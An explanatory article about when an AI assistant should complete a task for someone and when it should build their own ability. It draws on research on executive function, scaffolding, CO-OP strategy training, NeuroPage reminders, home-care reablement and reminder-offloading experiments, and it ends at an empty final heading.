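# When an AI assistant should do a task for someone and when it should build the person's own ability

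## The choice between doing a task and supporting the person who does it

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and carries out tasks such as drafting a document or planning a week. It can do a task for someone or support them in doing it, so that they plan, start and finish more on their own next time. Teachers, parents and occupational therapists (health professionals who help people manage everyday activities) faced this choice long before AI existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them. Which kind of help is better depends on the task, the person and what the person will have to do later.

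Three people might each ask an AI assistant to "write my overdue insurance appeal letter". One is an adult with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who writes good letters at work but has opened the insurer's refusal several times without getting past the first line of a reply. The appeal is due by midnight tonight, and missing the deadline means losing the money. Another is a student learning to write formal letters, whose teacher set the appeal as an exercise. It is a few days late, and no insurer will read it. The third has a brain injury and loses track of long documents halfway through. The insurer has allowed this person two more weeks, and there will be more letters like this for years.

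The adult with ADHD needs a finished letter tonight. The same letter is almost useless to the student, because the only purpose of the exercise is to practice writing one. If the assistant instead asks what reason the insurer gave and which document answers it, the student gets practice, but the adult with ADHD may well lose the appeal. For the person with the brain injury, neither reply is obviously right. A finished letter would take care of this appeal but wouldn't help with the next one. Questions might help this person build a routine that works for every appeal, or they might take up an afternoon and most of the person's concentration for the day. The assistant can't tell which reply is right from the wording of the request, because all three people typed the same thing.

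### Executive function and cognitive offloading

The adult with ADHD and the person with the brain injury both have trouble with executive function, the mental processes people use to set goals, plan, start and switch tasks, hold things in mind and check their own work. *Executive Functions*, a widely used review by the psychologist Adele Diamond (2013), describes them as the processes people need when acting automatically or on instinct would not be enough. Diamond identifies three core functions. Inhibition is control over one's attention, behaviour and impulses, including the discipline to stay on a task and finish it. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and work with it. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to change one's approach when circumstances change. Reasoning, problem solving and planning build on these three.

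Writing an appeal letter takes all of them. The writer has to keep the insurer's reason in mind while searching the policy, stay at the desk, and find another argument when the clause turns out to mean something else. Rehabilitation researchers divide executive function a little differently. *Managing executive dysfunction following acquired brain injury and stroke* (Dawson, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) names planning, monitoring, initiating and switching. The adult with ADHD has been unable to initiate, or get started.

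An assistant cannot easily work out which part has failed. In a later handbook chapter, *Executive functions*, Diamond (2020) warns that almost no test of executive function draws on only one function, so a child may fail a memory task because of poor inhibition. Similarly, a letter may be unwritten because the person could not plan it, could not start it, forgot it or never learned how to write that kind of letter, and a lesson in letter-writing helps only in the last case.

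*Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* credits the neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak with coining the term "executive functions", which she defined as the capacities behind "independent, purposive, self-serving behaviour". By that definition, a letter written by an assistant is poor evidence of the sender's executive function, although remembering to ask for help, and asking in time, is arguably some evidence of it.

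People constantly reduce the demands on these processes. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so that it takes less mental effort. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Lists, calendars and AI assistants can all be used this way, and asking an assistant to write a whole letter is offloading on a large scale. Diamond writes that using executive functions is effortful, so it makes sense to reduce the demands on them, for instance by writing notes. In the same chapter, Diamond also says that people can improve their executive functions at any age. These claims are compatible, and they don't settle whether an assistant should reduce the demands on a person's executive functions or help the person improve them.

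### Scaffolding, fading and the ladder of help

Scaffolding is help that lets a person do a task they cannot yet do alone, while leaving them the part they can do. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term to describe how a tutor helps a small child build a wooden pyramid, a goal "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts".

Wood (1986) describes how the researchers scored this. Mothers learned how the blocks fitted together and then taught their four-year-olds in any way they liked, knowing that the child would later have to build the pyramid alone. The researchers sorted every instruction into five levels of control. At the lowest level, the mother gave a general prompt ("Now you make something"). At the next, she named the next move ("Get four big blocks"). At the third, she pointed to the blocks, and at the fourth, she turned them so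 that the peg faced the hole. At the highest, she put the pieces together herself while the child watched. Good teaching meant giving more help at once when the child failed and less help the next time when the child succeeded. The more often mothers followed these two rules, the more their children could do alone afterwards.

The rules are harder to follow than they look. A trained experimenter followed them only about 85 per cent of the time, because the tutor has to watch the child, remember the last piece of help and respond quickly. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote address, treats each piece of help as a hypothesis about how much the learner needs. Wood also describes the strain of self-inhibition, which means suggesting an action and then holding back from doing it oneself.

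A similar ladder for the appeal letter has six rungs. The assistant does more of the work at each rung down the table.

| Help | What the assistant supplies | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A message that the appeal closes tonight | Everything else |
| Question | "What reason did the insurer give?" | Finds the answer and sees why it matters |
| Hint | The advice to answer the stated reason with a document | Chooses the document, plans and writes |
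| List of steps | The order of work, from finding the refusal to posting the reply | Carries out each step, including the writing |
| Partial draft | The opening, the claim details and a gap for the argument | Writes the argument, checks and sends |
| Finished letter | The whole text | Reads, corrects, signs and sends |

The ladder measures how much of the letter the assistant produces, not how much the help matters to the person. If the adult with ADHD had received a reminder and a fixed hour for writing two weeks ago, they might have needed no other help with this letter. Even a finished letter has to be sent, and someone who has trouble following through can receive a perfect draft at nine in the evening and still not have sent it at midnight.

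Wood distinguishes hints that solve only the problem at hand from strategic hints that learners can use again by themselves. For example, "Attach the physiotherapist's report" helps with one appeal, while "Find the reason they gave, then find the document that answers it" helps with most appeals.

Fading is the step-by-step withdrawal of help as the person's ability grows. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review by Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), describes a form of fading that memory therapists use, called the method of vanishing cues. The therapist shows a whole word, removes the last letter each time the person produces the word correctly, and puts a letter back after a mistake. An assistant could similarly fade its help with appeal letters by providing a full draft of the first, a draft without the argument for the next, and a list of steps after that.

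The education researcher Roy Pea (2004) argues in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, is part of what scaffolding means. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", in which people, tools and surroundings accomplish something together rather than one mind doing it alone. Pea does not treat this as a failure. Many activities that involve computers are impossible without them, so fading is "simply out of the question". By this definition, an assistant that writes all of a person's appeals for ten years may be giving excellent support, but it is not scaffolding, and its makers should not describe it as teaching.

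### What a therapist might aim for

The person with the brain injury could also take the letter to an occupational therapist, who would have three broad aims to choose from.

Remediation tries to restore or strengthen the impaired ability itself. Gopi and colleagues call this the restorative approach, which aims to return memory to roughly its level before the injury. Therapists traditionally had patients repeatedly drill word lists and paragraphs, on the theory that the brain is a "mental muscle", but Gopi and colleagues find little evidence that such drills restore function. A therapist taking this approach would set memory and attention exercises and hope that letters became easier along with everything else.

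Compensation gets the task done another way, such as with a device, a changed environment or another person's help, without changing the impairment. *Cognitive rehabilitation for functional neurological disorder* compares it to using crutches after a leg injury and gives alarms, calendars and digital memory notebooks as typical tools. A letter template and an assistant that writes the letter are both forms of compensation.

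Strategy training teaches a general routine for handling tasks, which the person then applies alone. The trial that Dawson and colleagues planned uses a programme called Cognitive Orientation to daily Occupational Performance (CO-OP), built on the routine Goal, Plan, Do, Check. For the letter, the person might set a goal (post the appeal by Friday), make a plan (find the refusal tonight, write on Wednesday morning), carry it out and check whether it worked. If Wednesday morning goes badly, the person changes the plan and tries again. The therapist can suggest plans, but the person decides which to try, because Dawson and colleagues consider finding the solution integral to the treatment. In every session, the therapist and the person also discuss where else the routine could be useful. The training is meant to produce transfer, which is improvement on tasks the person did not practise, such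 as filling in a tax form.

These aims overlap. *A Systematic Review on Strategy Training* covers a programme for people who have apraxia, a difficulty in carrying out purposeful actions, after a stroke. The programme works with the function patients still have and does not aim at recovery, and the review classes talking oneself through the steps as internal compensation. Some therapists would therefore class strategy training as compensation. The useful difference for an assistant's choice is that a person can still follow a memorised routine when the device is off.

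The choice between restoring an ability and compensating for a deficit depends partly on prognosis. *Returning to employment following allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplant* suggests restorative exercises for deficits that can improve, and checklists, planners and reminders for survivors with irreversible damage. This rule would be too narrow for AI assistants, because the adult with ADHD has no irreversible damage, yet compensation is still the sensible choice a few hours before a deadline.

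### Ability, importance and authority

An assistant's help can be judged by aided performance, which is how well the person and the assistant do together, or by unaided performance, which is how well the person does when the assistant is absent. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured both in one sitting. Participants solved a series of fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and then the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Compared with people who worked without AI, these participants did better while they had the assistant and worse after it was removed.

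People can perform poorly without help because they have lost a skill or because they never acquired it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it could happen to the adult with ADHD if an assistant wrote all of their letters for years. The student doesn't have the skill yet and risks never acquiring it. For the person with the brain injury, an unaided test may miss the purpose of the help, as a walking test without crutches would, but it does show what happens when the assistant is unavailable.

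Arguments about AI help often conflate three questions: how the help affects a person's ability, whether that ability matters to this person, and who decides. Liu and colleagues, for example, conclude from a drop in unaided performance that AI systems should optimize for long-term human capability and autonomy. The drop is evidence about ability, and they caution against extending it to all tasks. Their conclusion also assumes that people want to keep the ability, or ought to, and that a designer may act on this when a user has asked for something else. Both assumptions may hold for a student learning fractions, but they are much less plausible for an adult who files one insurance appeal in a decade.

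The person's own view of what matters strongly influences therapy. In the trial that Dawson and colleagues planned, participants name five or six everyday activities that they need to do, want to do or are expected to do, and turn them into goals, such as making dinner for the family three nights a week. The participant chooses one goal to train on and a research assistant picks two more at random, so somebody who never names letter-writing gets no training in it. A person can also decide, after thinking it over, that they are content to depend on help with letters permanently. Such endorsed reliance differs from dependence that the person never considered, even if the behaviour looks the same.

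Leaving every decision to the person also has a drawback. Wood built computer tutors that gave help only when the learner asked for it, because nobody could specify in advance how long a given child should struggle. But Wood reports that children who know less are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they need it and less able to use it when they get it. An assistant that waits for the right request may therefore be least useful to the people who need it most. Whether that justifies overriding an adult's plain request is a separate question, because Wood's evidence is about children being taught, not adults asking someone to deal with an insurer.

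Most people who ask for a letter don't say whether they want it written for them or want help writing it themselves, so the assistant's default decides. Developers train assistants largely on people's immediate ratings of answers, and a finished task easily earns a high rating. Liu and colleagues call current systems "short-sighted collaborators" because they tend to give instant and complete responses. This tendency serves the adult with ADHD well tonight, but the student gets the same finished letter unless they know to ask for something else.

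## Clinical trials in occupational therapy, memory aids and home care

Occupational therapists and home-care workers choose every day between doing a task for someone and teaching the person to do it. Researchers have tested some of these choices in randomised trials, which assign people to different kinds of help by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the help. Hardly any of these trials involved an AI assistant, but they are still relevant because many participants had trouble with executive function and several research teams kept measuring after the help had stopped.

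### How CO-OP works

CO-OP is a strategy training programme built on the routine Goal, Plan, Do, Check. It starts with an interview called the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure, in which people choose their goals. They rate each activity from 1 to 10 for importance, how well they can do it now and how satisfied they are with that. After the therapy, researchers ask for the last two ratings again to see whether it worked.

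A man with a brain injury might want to cook dinner for his family but keep burning the rice. The therapist teaches him the four-word routine and then uses guided discovery, which means asking questions and describing what happened without telling him what to do. First they look for where the cooking goes wrong. The therapist might ask, "What did you do between putting the rice on and smelling the smoke?" Once he realises that he left the kitchen to lay the table, the therapist asks what he could change. He might suggest setting a timer, or laying the table before he turns on the stove. He picks one of these plans, tries it and checks the result.

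In the version of CO-OP for adults with brain injuries, people record their progress in a workbook and practise the routine on extra goals. They are also encouraged to plan how they will keep going after the last session, and who will support them and hold them to it.

CO-OP does not rule out compensation, such as using a timer. The man in the example relies on a device, but he found the problem and chose the device himself, so he may be able to do the same the next time he forgets a running bath. An assistant that supports someone's planning can likewise recommend reminders and templates.

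### Testing CO-OP against usual therapy

Dawson, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the CO-OP Approach to Usual Occupational Therapy for Adults*, report the trial they had planned in 2013. They recruited 87 adults in and around Toronto who had executive dysfunction after a brain injury, on average more than five years earlier. People in both groups could have up to 15 one-hour sessions at home. Therapists in the comparison group practised activities with people, suggested changes to the task or the home, and recommended equipment. Their supervisor was meant to steer these therapists away from strategy training.

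In both groups, therapists worked on three of each person's goals and did not discuss the other two or three. The main outcome was the change in people's ratings of these untrained goals, because improvement there would suggest that skills had carried over from the trained ones. The staff who collected the ratings did not know which therapy anyone had received.

| Self-rating (1 to 10) | Gain after therapy: CO-OP | Gain after therapy: usual | Adjusted difference after therapy | Gain at three-month follow-up: CO-OP | Gain at three-month follow-up: usual |
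|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, trained goals | 2.99 | 2.32 | 1.24 | 2.62 | 1.75 |
| Satisfaction, trained goals | 3.71 | 2.44 | 1.43 | 3.21 | 1.83 |
| Performance, untrained goals | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| Satisfaction, untrained goals | 2.13 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 2.18 | 1.67 |

The adjusted difference compares the two groups' final ratings after allowing for their starting ratings. On this comparison, the CO-OP group did better on all four ratings, although the result for untrained performance was borderline (p = 0.05). Three months later, the CO-OP group was still significantly ahead on trained goals but not on untrained ones. The abstract's statement that the benefits were not retained is therefore too pessimistic about the trained goals. The follow-up figures cover only 67 people, partly because the funding ran out before the researchers could test 14 others.

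The evidence for transfer is weaker than it appears from the adjusted figures. Ratings of performance on untrained tasks rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 1.36 points with CO-OP and 1.25 with usual therapy. The CO-OP group's ratings were about a point higher after therapy, but also before it (4.00 against 3.04). At three months, the usual therapy group had gained more.

The adjusted figure is reasonable because chance produced the gap in starting ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate themselves again. The usual therapy group may have gained something simply because it started low, which could hide a real advantage for CO-OP. The published standard deviations also imply that starting and final ratings of untrained performance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.06 in each group. That supports comparing final ratings instead of gains,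 but it also raises doubts about the measure, since one would expect people's ratings of the same few activities, ten weeks apart, to be correlated.

The CO-OP group also had more therapy, with an average of 14.5 sessions compared with 8.1 in the usual therapy group. Therapists could stop early if they and the participant agreed that they had got as far as they could, and this happened more often in usual therapy. The CO-OP group's advantage may come partly from six extra hours of a therapist's attention. Or CO-OP may have lasted longer because it gives people more to work on. The extra hours took up participants' time as well, and an AI assistant that teaches through questions would also take more of its users' time than one that gives answers.

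All of the main outcomes were self-ratings. People who have spent weeks learning to check their own performance may judge it differently afterwards, even if an observer would see no change. Dawson and colleagues found almost no difference between the groups on tests of executive function. The exception was a test of planning and working memory at the three-month follow-up, and they say this result may be spurious. A questionnaire about executive problems in everyday life also showed no advantage for CO-OP. If the therapy helped, it probably taught people to work around their impairment without reducing it much.

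A small study of children used a better measure of performance, but it had no comparison group. *Transfer of skills acquired through Cognitive Orientation to daily Occupational Performance* (Vezinat, Lebrault and colleagues, 2025) followed 11 children and teenagers with executive function deficits after a brain injury. When their CO-OP sessions ended, they each chose three new goals, for which they received no therapy. The researchers filmed them attempting the goals over the next six months and gave the videos, in random order, to raters who didn't know when each one was made. By six months, performance on 22 of 32 goals had improved by at least one level on a five-level scale. A child can improve by one level without reaching the goal, and children often get better at things in six months anyway. The children also seemed to progress more when their parents had been involved in the therapy,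 for instance by reminding them to use a strategy at home.

An AI assistant could easily ask a CO-OP therapist's questions, but it would usually have less information. A therapist can watch the man leave the kitchen, while an assistant may know only what he types. He can't report a mistake he hasn't noticed, and people with executive dysfunction often fail to monitor themselves.

The Toronto trial also did not compare asking questions with handing over a finished letter. The therapists in the comparison group taught and adapted, giving advice where CO-OP uses questions, but they did not do people's tasks for them. The trial gives some support for using questions to help the person with the brain injury work through a routine for their insurance appeal, at least for the kind of letter they practise. It can't show that this would serve them better than having the letters written for them.

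### Reminders by pager

The NeuroPage service sends people reminders at times they arranged beforehand, originally to a pager and later to a mobile phone. It is a form of compensation at the lowest level of help.

Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, tested a pager with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation, mostly after a head injury or a stroke. In this crossover trial, one group used the pager for seven weeks while the other waited, and then the groups swapped. More than 80 per cent of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful with the pager than before it at everyday activities such as looking after themselves, taking medication and keeping appointments. This figure excludes people who dropped out, some of whom may have found the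 pager less useful.

Most of the people who improved were still doing significantly better seven weeks after they returned the pager. In *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system*, Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2005) separately analysed the 63 participants with traumatic head injuries, whose results show the size of this lasting gain most clearly. Each participant chose the tasks they wanted reminders for. The group that had the pager first completed 47 per cent of their tasks before the trial, 72 per cent with the pager and 67 per cent after returning it, so they kept about four-fifths of the improvement. The group that had to wait for the pager went from 48 to 49 per cent while waiting and reached 74 per cent with it, so listing and recording tasks does not by itself explain the gain.

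A memory aid can go on helping people after they have returned it, probably because the reminders helped them build a habit. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, a review, describes how people can link an action to a cue in their day, such as taking medication when they brush their teeth. If the link is strong enough, the action tends to follow the cue automatically. Someone whose pager has gone off at breakfast every day for seven weeks may start to take their tablets with breakfast itself as the cue, even if their memory has not improved.

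*Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) compares the head-injury group with 36 participants who had had a stroke. The pager helped both groups, but after returning it, the head-injury group as a whole kept its improvement while the stroke group fell back to where it had started. The stroke participants were older, had more recent injuries and had poorer executive function. Within the head-injury group too, people with poorer executive function kept less of the gain, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. The researchers suggest that executive dysfunction affects whether a few weeks with a pager are enough to establish a routine that continues without it.

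This is a reason not to reduce help gradually on a fixed schedule. The people who most need reminders may be the least able to manage without them, so for some of them it makes sense to keep the pager. An assistant could test whether someone still needs a reminder by pausing it for a week, with the person's agreement, and restoring it if they miss the task.

A trial with a stricter comparison suggests that the content of the messages matters. Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis*, sent 38 people reminders during one period and texts about news or sport during another. People forgot 9 per cent of the items in their daily diaries when they received reminders and 31 per cent when they received the other texts. They were also less distressed with reminders, but their scores on a questionnaire about everyday memory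 did not differ. This fits the view that the service helped people complete tasks without changing their memory more generally.

Some people can be helped by a reminder that doesn't name the task. *The efficacy of prospective memory rehabilitation plus metacognitive skills training*, a trial protocol, describes an experiment in which 20 people with brain injuries received "content-free" text messages. These prompted them to monitor what they were doing but mentioned no specific task. Their performance improved more on days with messages than on days without. They presumably still knew what they had meant to do and needed a prompt to think of it. An AI assistant could offer the same help by asking, "Is there anything you meant to do this afternoon?"

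A reminder only works if somebody sets it up, which takes executive function. Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *AppReminders*, assigned 29 people with brain injuries to one of two reminder apps, and only 21 attended a session on using them. The person also has to be willing to use the aid. *Google Calendar* is a case study of a man with severe memory problems who rejected other memory strategies because they might carry a stigma. People like him are more likely to accept an assistant on an ordinary phone, and it could offer to create the reminder during a conversation about something else.

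The lasting gain from NeuroPage may have come from habit. With a pager, people still took their own tablets and got themselves to their own appointments, and they repeated these actions for weeks, often at the same time of day. The gain therefore does not show that people learn from any help they receive often enough. Someone who gets finished letters from an assistant practises only asking for them. They may become very reliable at asking in time, which is of some use to the adult with ADHD, but there is no reason to expect them to get better at writing the letters.

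### Exercising the impaired ability

Computerised cognitive training is a form of remediation. People practise exercises on a screen, such as remembering a growing sequence of items, in the hope that a stronger working memory will help them outside the exercises.

Researchers have tested computerised cognitive training extensively in people with ADHD. *Computerized cognitive training in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (Westwood, Parlatini and colleagues, 2023) combined randomised trials published up to January 2022, concentrating on blinded and objective outcomes. Training produced small to moderate improvements on tests of short-term and working memory, but these gains did not transfer to other executive functions or to academic results. Inattention also fell slightly for a short time, but only in the setting where the training took place. The researchers call this effect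 "of likely limited clinical importance" (quoted in ADHD Evidence Project, *Meta-analysis Finds Limited Benefits from Computerized Cognitive Training*).

Some results were better about six months after training, when Westwood and colleagues found improvements in verbal working memory, reading comprehension and ratings of executive function. Only five to seven trials had followed people for that long, so these results could easily change. Programmes that trained several processes at once did no better than those that trained working memory alone. For adults, Simply Psychology's *Computerized Training for ADHD* summarises another meta-analysis from 2023, which found quite limited benefits for symptoms and daily functioning.

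The protocol that describes the content-free messages also reports a study that compared compensation training, remedial training and a self-help group in 72 adults with memory problems. People in both training groups later reported using more mental memory techniques than people in the self-help group. Those who had learned to compensate were also in a significantly better emotional state. On these results, an aid does not seem to stop people from using their own memory, and it may make living with a poor memory less upsetting.

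The ADHD results weaken the argument that an assistant should leave planning to the person as exercise for their executive function. That argument assumes that practice on one task improves planning in general, and even programmes designed to produce such broad transfer have mostly failed to do so. A person who plans their own appeal letter may well get better at planning appeal letters, which can be a good reason to let them do it, but that benefit is much narrower. Tools built specifically for people with ADHD have been studied separately, mostly for whether they help people get tasks done.

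### Home care and learned dependence

Home care offers the closest comparison between doing a task for someone and helping them do it. Each morning, a carer can wash an older woman's face or hand her the flannel to wash it herself.

The psychologist Margret Baltes observed residents and staff in nursing homes and brought the work together in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996). When residents acted dependently during washing, dressing or eating, staff usually helped. When residents managed by themselves, staff mostly ignored them. Baltes called this pattern the dependency-support script and argued that residents learned much of their dependence because it reliably brought them human contact. This differs from learned helplessness, in which people give up because nothing they do has any effect.

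Later researchers describe similar problems. *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)*, a protocol for a Swedish trial, cites studies showing that living in a care home often has a "passivating effect". Rooijackers, Zijlstra and colleagues (2021), in *Process evaluation of a reablement training program for homecare staff*, asked Dutch home-care staff why they still took over tasks that their clients could do. Many blamed time pressure, since doing a task is quicker than waiting for the client to do it. Others had learned to do everything for clients and found it hard to see the job differently. Clients and their families also resisted. Some clients felt too old or too weak, some felt entitled to care, and some were afraid of losing it. One woman was slowly doing more for herself, but her son kept telling her to leave things for the carer.

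Not all of this applies to an AI assistant. It has no busy morning round, so it could wait while someone tries. People also don't have to appear helpless to keep a chatbot's attention, because it will reply just as readily if they say they wrote the letter themselves. But getting the task done still rewards them for asking, even without company, and they may be short of time even if the assistant isn't.

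### Trials of reablement

Reablement is a form of home care that staff often describe as "doing with" instead of "doing for". For a limited period, usually six to twelve weeks, a team of carers and therapists helps an older person work towards goals the person has chosen, such as showering alone or catching a bus.

*Time-limited home-care reablement services (up to 12 weeks) for supporting older adults*, a 2016 review from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, covers the only two trials that met its criteria by 2015, one with 750 people in Australia and one with 61 in Norway. Only 249 of these 811 people were included in the result for everyday functioning. Nine to twelve months later, those who had received reablement were slightly more independent than those who had received usual care (standardised mean difference −0.30, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.53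 to −0.06; lower scores mean greater independence). The average person in the reablement group did better than about 62 per cent of people who received usual care. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality and concluded that it neither supported nor refuted reablement. Neither trial reported whether people were satisfied with the service.

In the Norwegian trial, reported by Tuntland, Aaslund and colleagues in *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults*, the comparison group received usual care, which mostly meant the help they had applied for, such as practical assistance, an alarm or delivered meals. The trial therefore came close to comparing teaching people to do tasks with doing the tasks for them. After ten weeks of reablement, people rated their performance of the activities they had chosen 1.5 points higher than the comparison group did on the ten-point scale that Dawson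 and colleagues also used. The difference was still 1.4 points at nine months. Reablement took no more staff hours overall, although therapists provided more of them.

Physical capacity and quality of life did not differ between the groups. The ratings were open to bias, because people in the reablement group were judging activities their carers had worked on with them. The assessors were not supposed to know which care each person had received, but this succeeded in only about 63 per cent of cases. The results for people's own priorities are encouraging, but the trial, with 61 participants in one rural municipality, was too small to settle much.

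A larger Swedish trial by Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues (2025), *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden*, assigned 237 people with an average age of nearly 84 to up to three months of intensive reablement or to ordinary home care. Both groups improved in life satisfaction, health and physical ability, and kept the improvement three months later. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The reablement group then needed an average of 30.7 hours of home care, against 33.5 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

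Gustafsson and colleagues describe reablement as about as effective as ordinary care. That is generous, because they had predicted that it would be better and their team spent twice as much time with each person. Many people apply for home care at a low point, such as after a hospital stay, and some would probably have recovered with either service. The researchers also offer an interpretation that is more useful for thinking about AI. Reablement demanded more of people, yet they reported the same well-being as people who had more done for them. If that holds elsewhere, asking people to do more need not make them unhappy, at least when they have chosen the goals and someone is there to help.

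The Dutch programme "Stay Active at Home" trained existing home-care staff to encourage clients to do things themselves, using meetings, practical assignments and newsletters over nine months. *Effectiveness of a reablement training program for homecare staff* reports the main result of a trial with ten nursing teams and 264 clients. Clients of the trained staff spent no less time sitting still than other clients, as measured by wrist sensors. Rooijackers (2022), in *Supporting older adults to STAY ACTIVE AT HOME*, adds that their physical functioning was slightly worse, by 0.6 points on a test scored from 0 to 12. Clients did better at household and similar everyday tasks in the one area where staff had followed the programme most closely, but this finding came from a subgroup analysis, which can easily produce a positive result by chance.

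Rooijackers notes that the researchers had no information on what staff did in clients' homes, so the trial may not have tested "doing with" at all. Staff attended 73 per cent of the meetings on average and generally liked them, but some changed their work more than others. The training did not help clients, but we can't tell from the trial whether they would have benefited if every carer had encouraged them to do tasks such as washing themselves.

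Developers can check this more easily with an AI assistant, because they can read a sample of conversations and count how often it took over. They may also find it easier to change an assistant's behaviour than the habits of 154 carers. Changing what users expect could be harder. Rooijackers and colleagues found that new clients accepted the approach more readily than people who were used to having things done for them. Users whose assistant has written complete letters for them for years may similarly object, perhaps with good reason, when it starts asking questions.

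Home care also differs from office work because washing and dressing keep the body moving. An older person who stops doing them may lose strength that they need for everything else, while someone who stops writing insurance appeals loses little more than practice at writing. Reablement trials also tend to treat doing things without help as the goal, while many people in the disability movement define independence as control over their lives, including the help they receive.

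### Reablement by voice assistant

In a pilot trial published in October 2026 (*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*), Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues recruited 30 Australians aged 60 to 85 who reported a diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Half received an Amazon Echo Show, a voice assistant with a screen, for twelve weeks. The other half received their usual care and weekly emails with factsheets.

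Each person in the voice-assistant group met a psychologist by video call, together with a relative or other care partner, and chose two or three goals. These included getting to a weekly community activity, taking medication and writing a life story. The researchers then loaded a personal programme onto the device, which delivered 7 to 52 prompts a week at times the person preferred. People could also open the programme by voice.

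Nine of the 15 people met or exceeded their goals by their own account, with input from their care partners. On average, people responded to their goal prompts in 70 per cent of the possible weeks, slightly above the researchers' target. They rated the system's usability at 56 out of 100, which the researchers call marginally acceptable. The researchers had to withdraw the module for cooking from recipes after two weeks, because the timing of the device's responses and its voice commands didn't work well enough.

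The goal results are hard to interpret because the comparison group did not set any goals. Choosing a goal with a psychologist and a relative may be enough to make people act on it, even if they never use the device. The voice-assistant group reported using more memory strategies than the comparison group, but this result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. Use of the device's own alarms and lists may also explain the difference. Care partners saw no difference in how well people managed daily activities.

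Much of this programme was compensation, although the word "reablement" in its name suggests that people regain an ability. The device reminded people about appointments and medication, played them podcasts and prompted them to do chores. Compensation is reasonable for people with dementia, whose abilities are likely to decline whatever they practise. But the researchers could not have detected a regained ability, because they made all their measurements while people still had the device. The NeuroPage researchers tested for this by asking people to return their pagers and counting completed tasks again seven weeks later.

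In the pilot, the psychologist helped people decide what they wanted before the device prompted them to do anything, and a relative who knew their daily life took part in the conversation. A current AI assistant could hold such a conversation by itself, but it is unknown whether people with dementia would choose equally suitable goals with it, because Yiannis and colleagues left that part to the psychologist.

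## Experiments that give people an aid and then take it away

Like the NeuroPage researchers, laboratory researchers test aids by taking them away, but over a much shorter time. They give people an aid for a few minutes, remove it, and compare their performance with that of people who never had it. The participants are mostly students or adults recruited online, not patients, and they work on puzzles, sums and quizzes instead of their own errands. This lets the researchers control exactly what help each person gets, which is much harder in people's homes.

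### Whether people ask for more help than they need

An assistant that helps whenever someone asks relies on people to know when they need help. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) studied how well people judge when they need help remembering in *Optimal Use of Reminders*. In their task, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles briefly appear in a colour, which means they must go to the side of that colour when their turn comes. Several of these instructions are pending at once, so people who rely on memory forget many of them. They can also set a reminder by dragging a circle next to the correct side as soon as it appears, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door so as not to forget it.

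Participants repeatedly choose between two rates of pay. If they rely on memory, they earn the maximum, for example 10 points, for each special circle they get right. If they use reminders, they earn less per circle, and the amount changes from trial to trial. On some trials they have no choice, and the researchers use these to measure each person's accuracy with and without reminders. They can then calculate the rate at which both options earn the same:

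break-even rate = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review by the same research group, gives the example of someone who gets 55 per cent of the circles right from memory and all of them with reminders. At 10 points per correct circle, this person averages 5.5 points per circle from memory. They should therefore rely on memory when each correct circle with reminders is worth 5 points, and use reminders when it is worth 6. Someone with a worse memory should switch to reminders at a lower value. The researchers compare this ideal switching value with the value at which the person actually switches.

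People tend to choose reminders when they would earn more from memory. This bias is small and fairly stable in each person. In *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, a study of 600 people, participants switched to reminders on average about half a point below their break-even rate. The person in the example would then accept reminders at 5 points instead of 5.5, and would lose at most half a point per circle.

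People use too many reminders partly because they have too little confidence in their memory. The 600 participants underestimated their own accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points on average, and the less confident they were, the more they favoured reminders. In one of the experiments that Gilbert and colleagues review, people's predictions about their memory were unrelated to how good it was, but still influenced how many reminders they set. Low confidence can't explain everything, because people who overestimate their memory can also use too many reminders, perhaps to avoid effort. Low confidence isn't universal either. Participants in a brain-imaging study, *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, got about 60 per cent right from memory and 96 per cent with reminders, and their predictions matched both figures.

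*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines the best choice as the one that balances the time and effort of using reminders against benefits such as better accuracy, so "too many reminders" means more than that balance justifies. This definition leaves out any later effect on the person's memory, which could make reminders less worthwhile than they seem. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Forgetting a circle loses a few points, but forgetting an appeal deadline can cost thousands of pounds, so it is sensible to set a reminder for the deadline even if it proves unnecessary. The experiments show that a request for help is imperfect evidence that the person needs it, but the error is too small to justify an assistant routinely second-guessing people.

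### What people remember after the aid has gone

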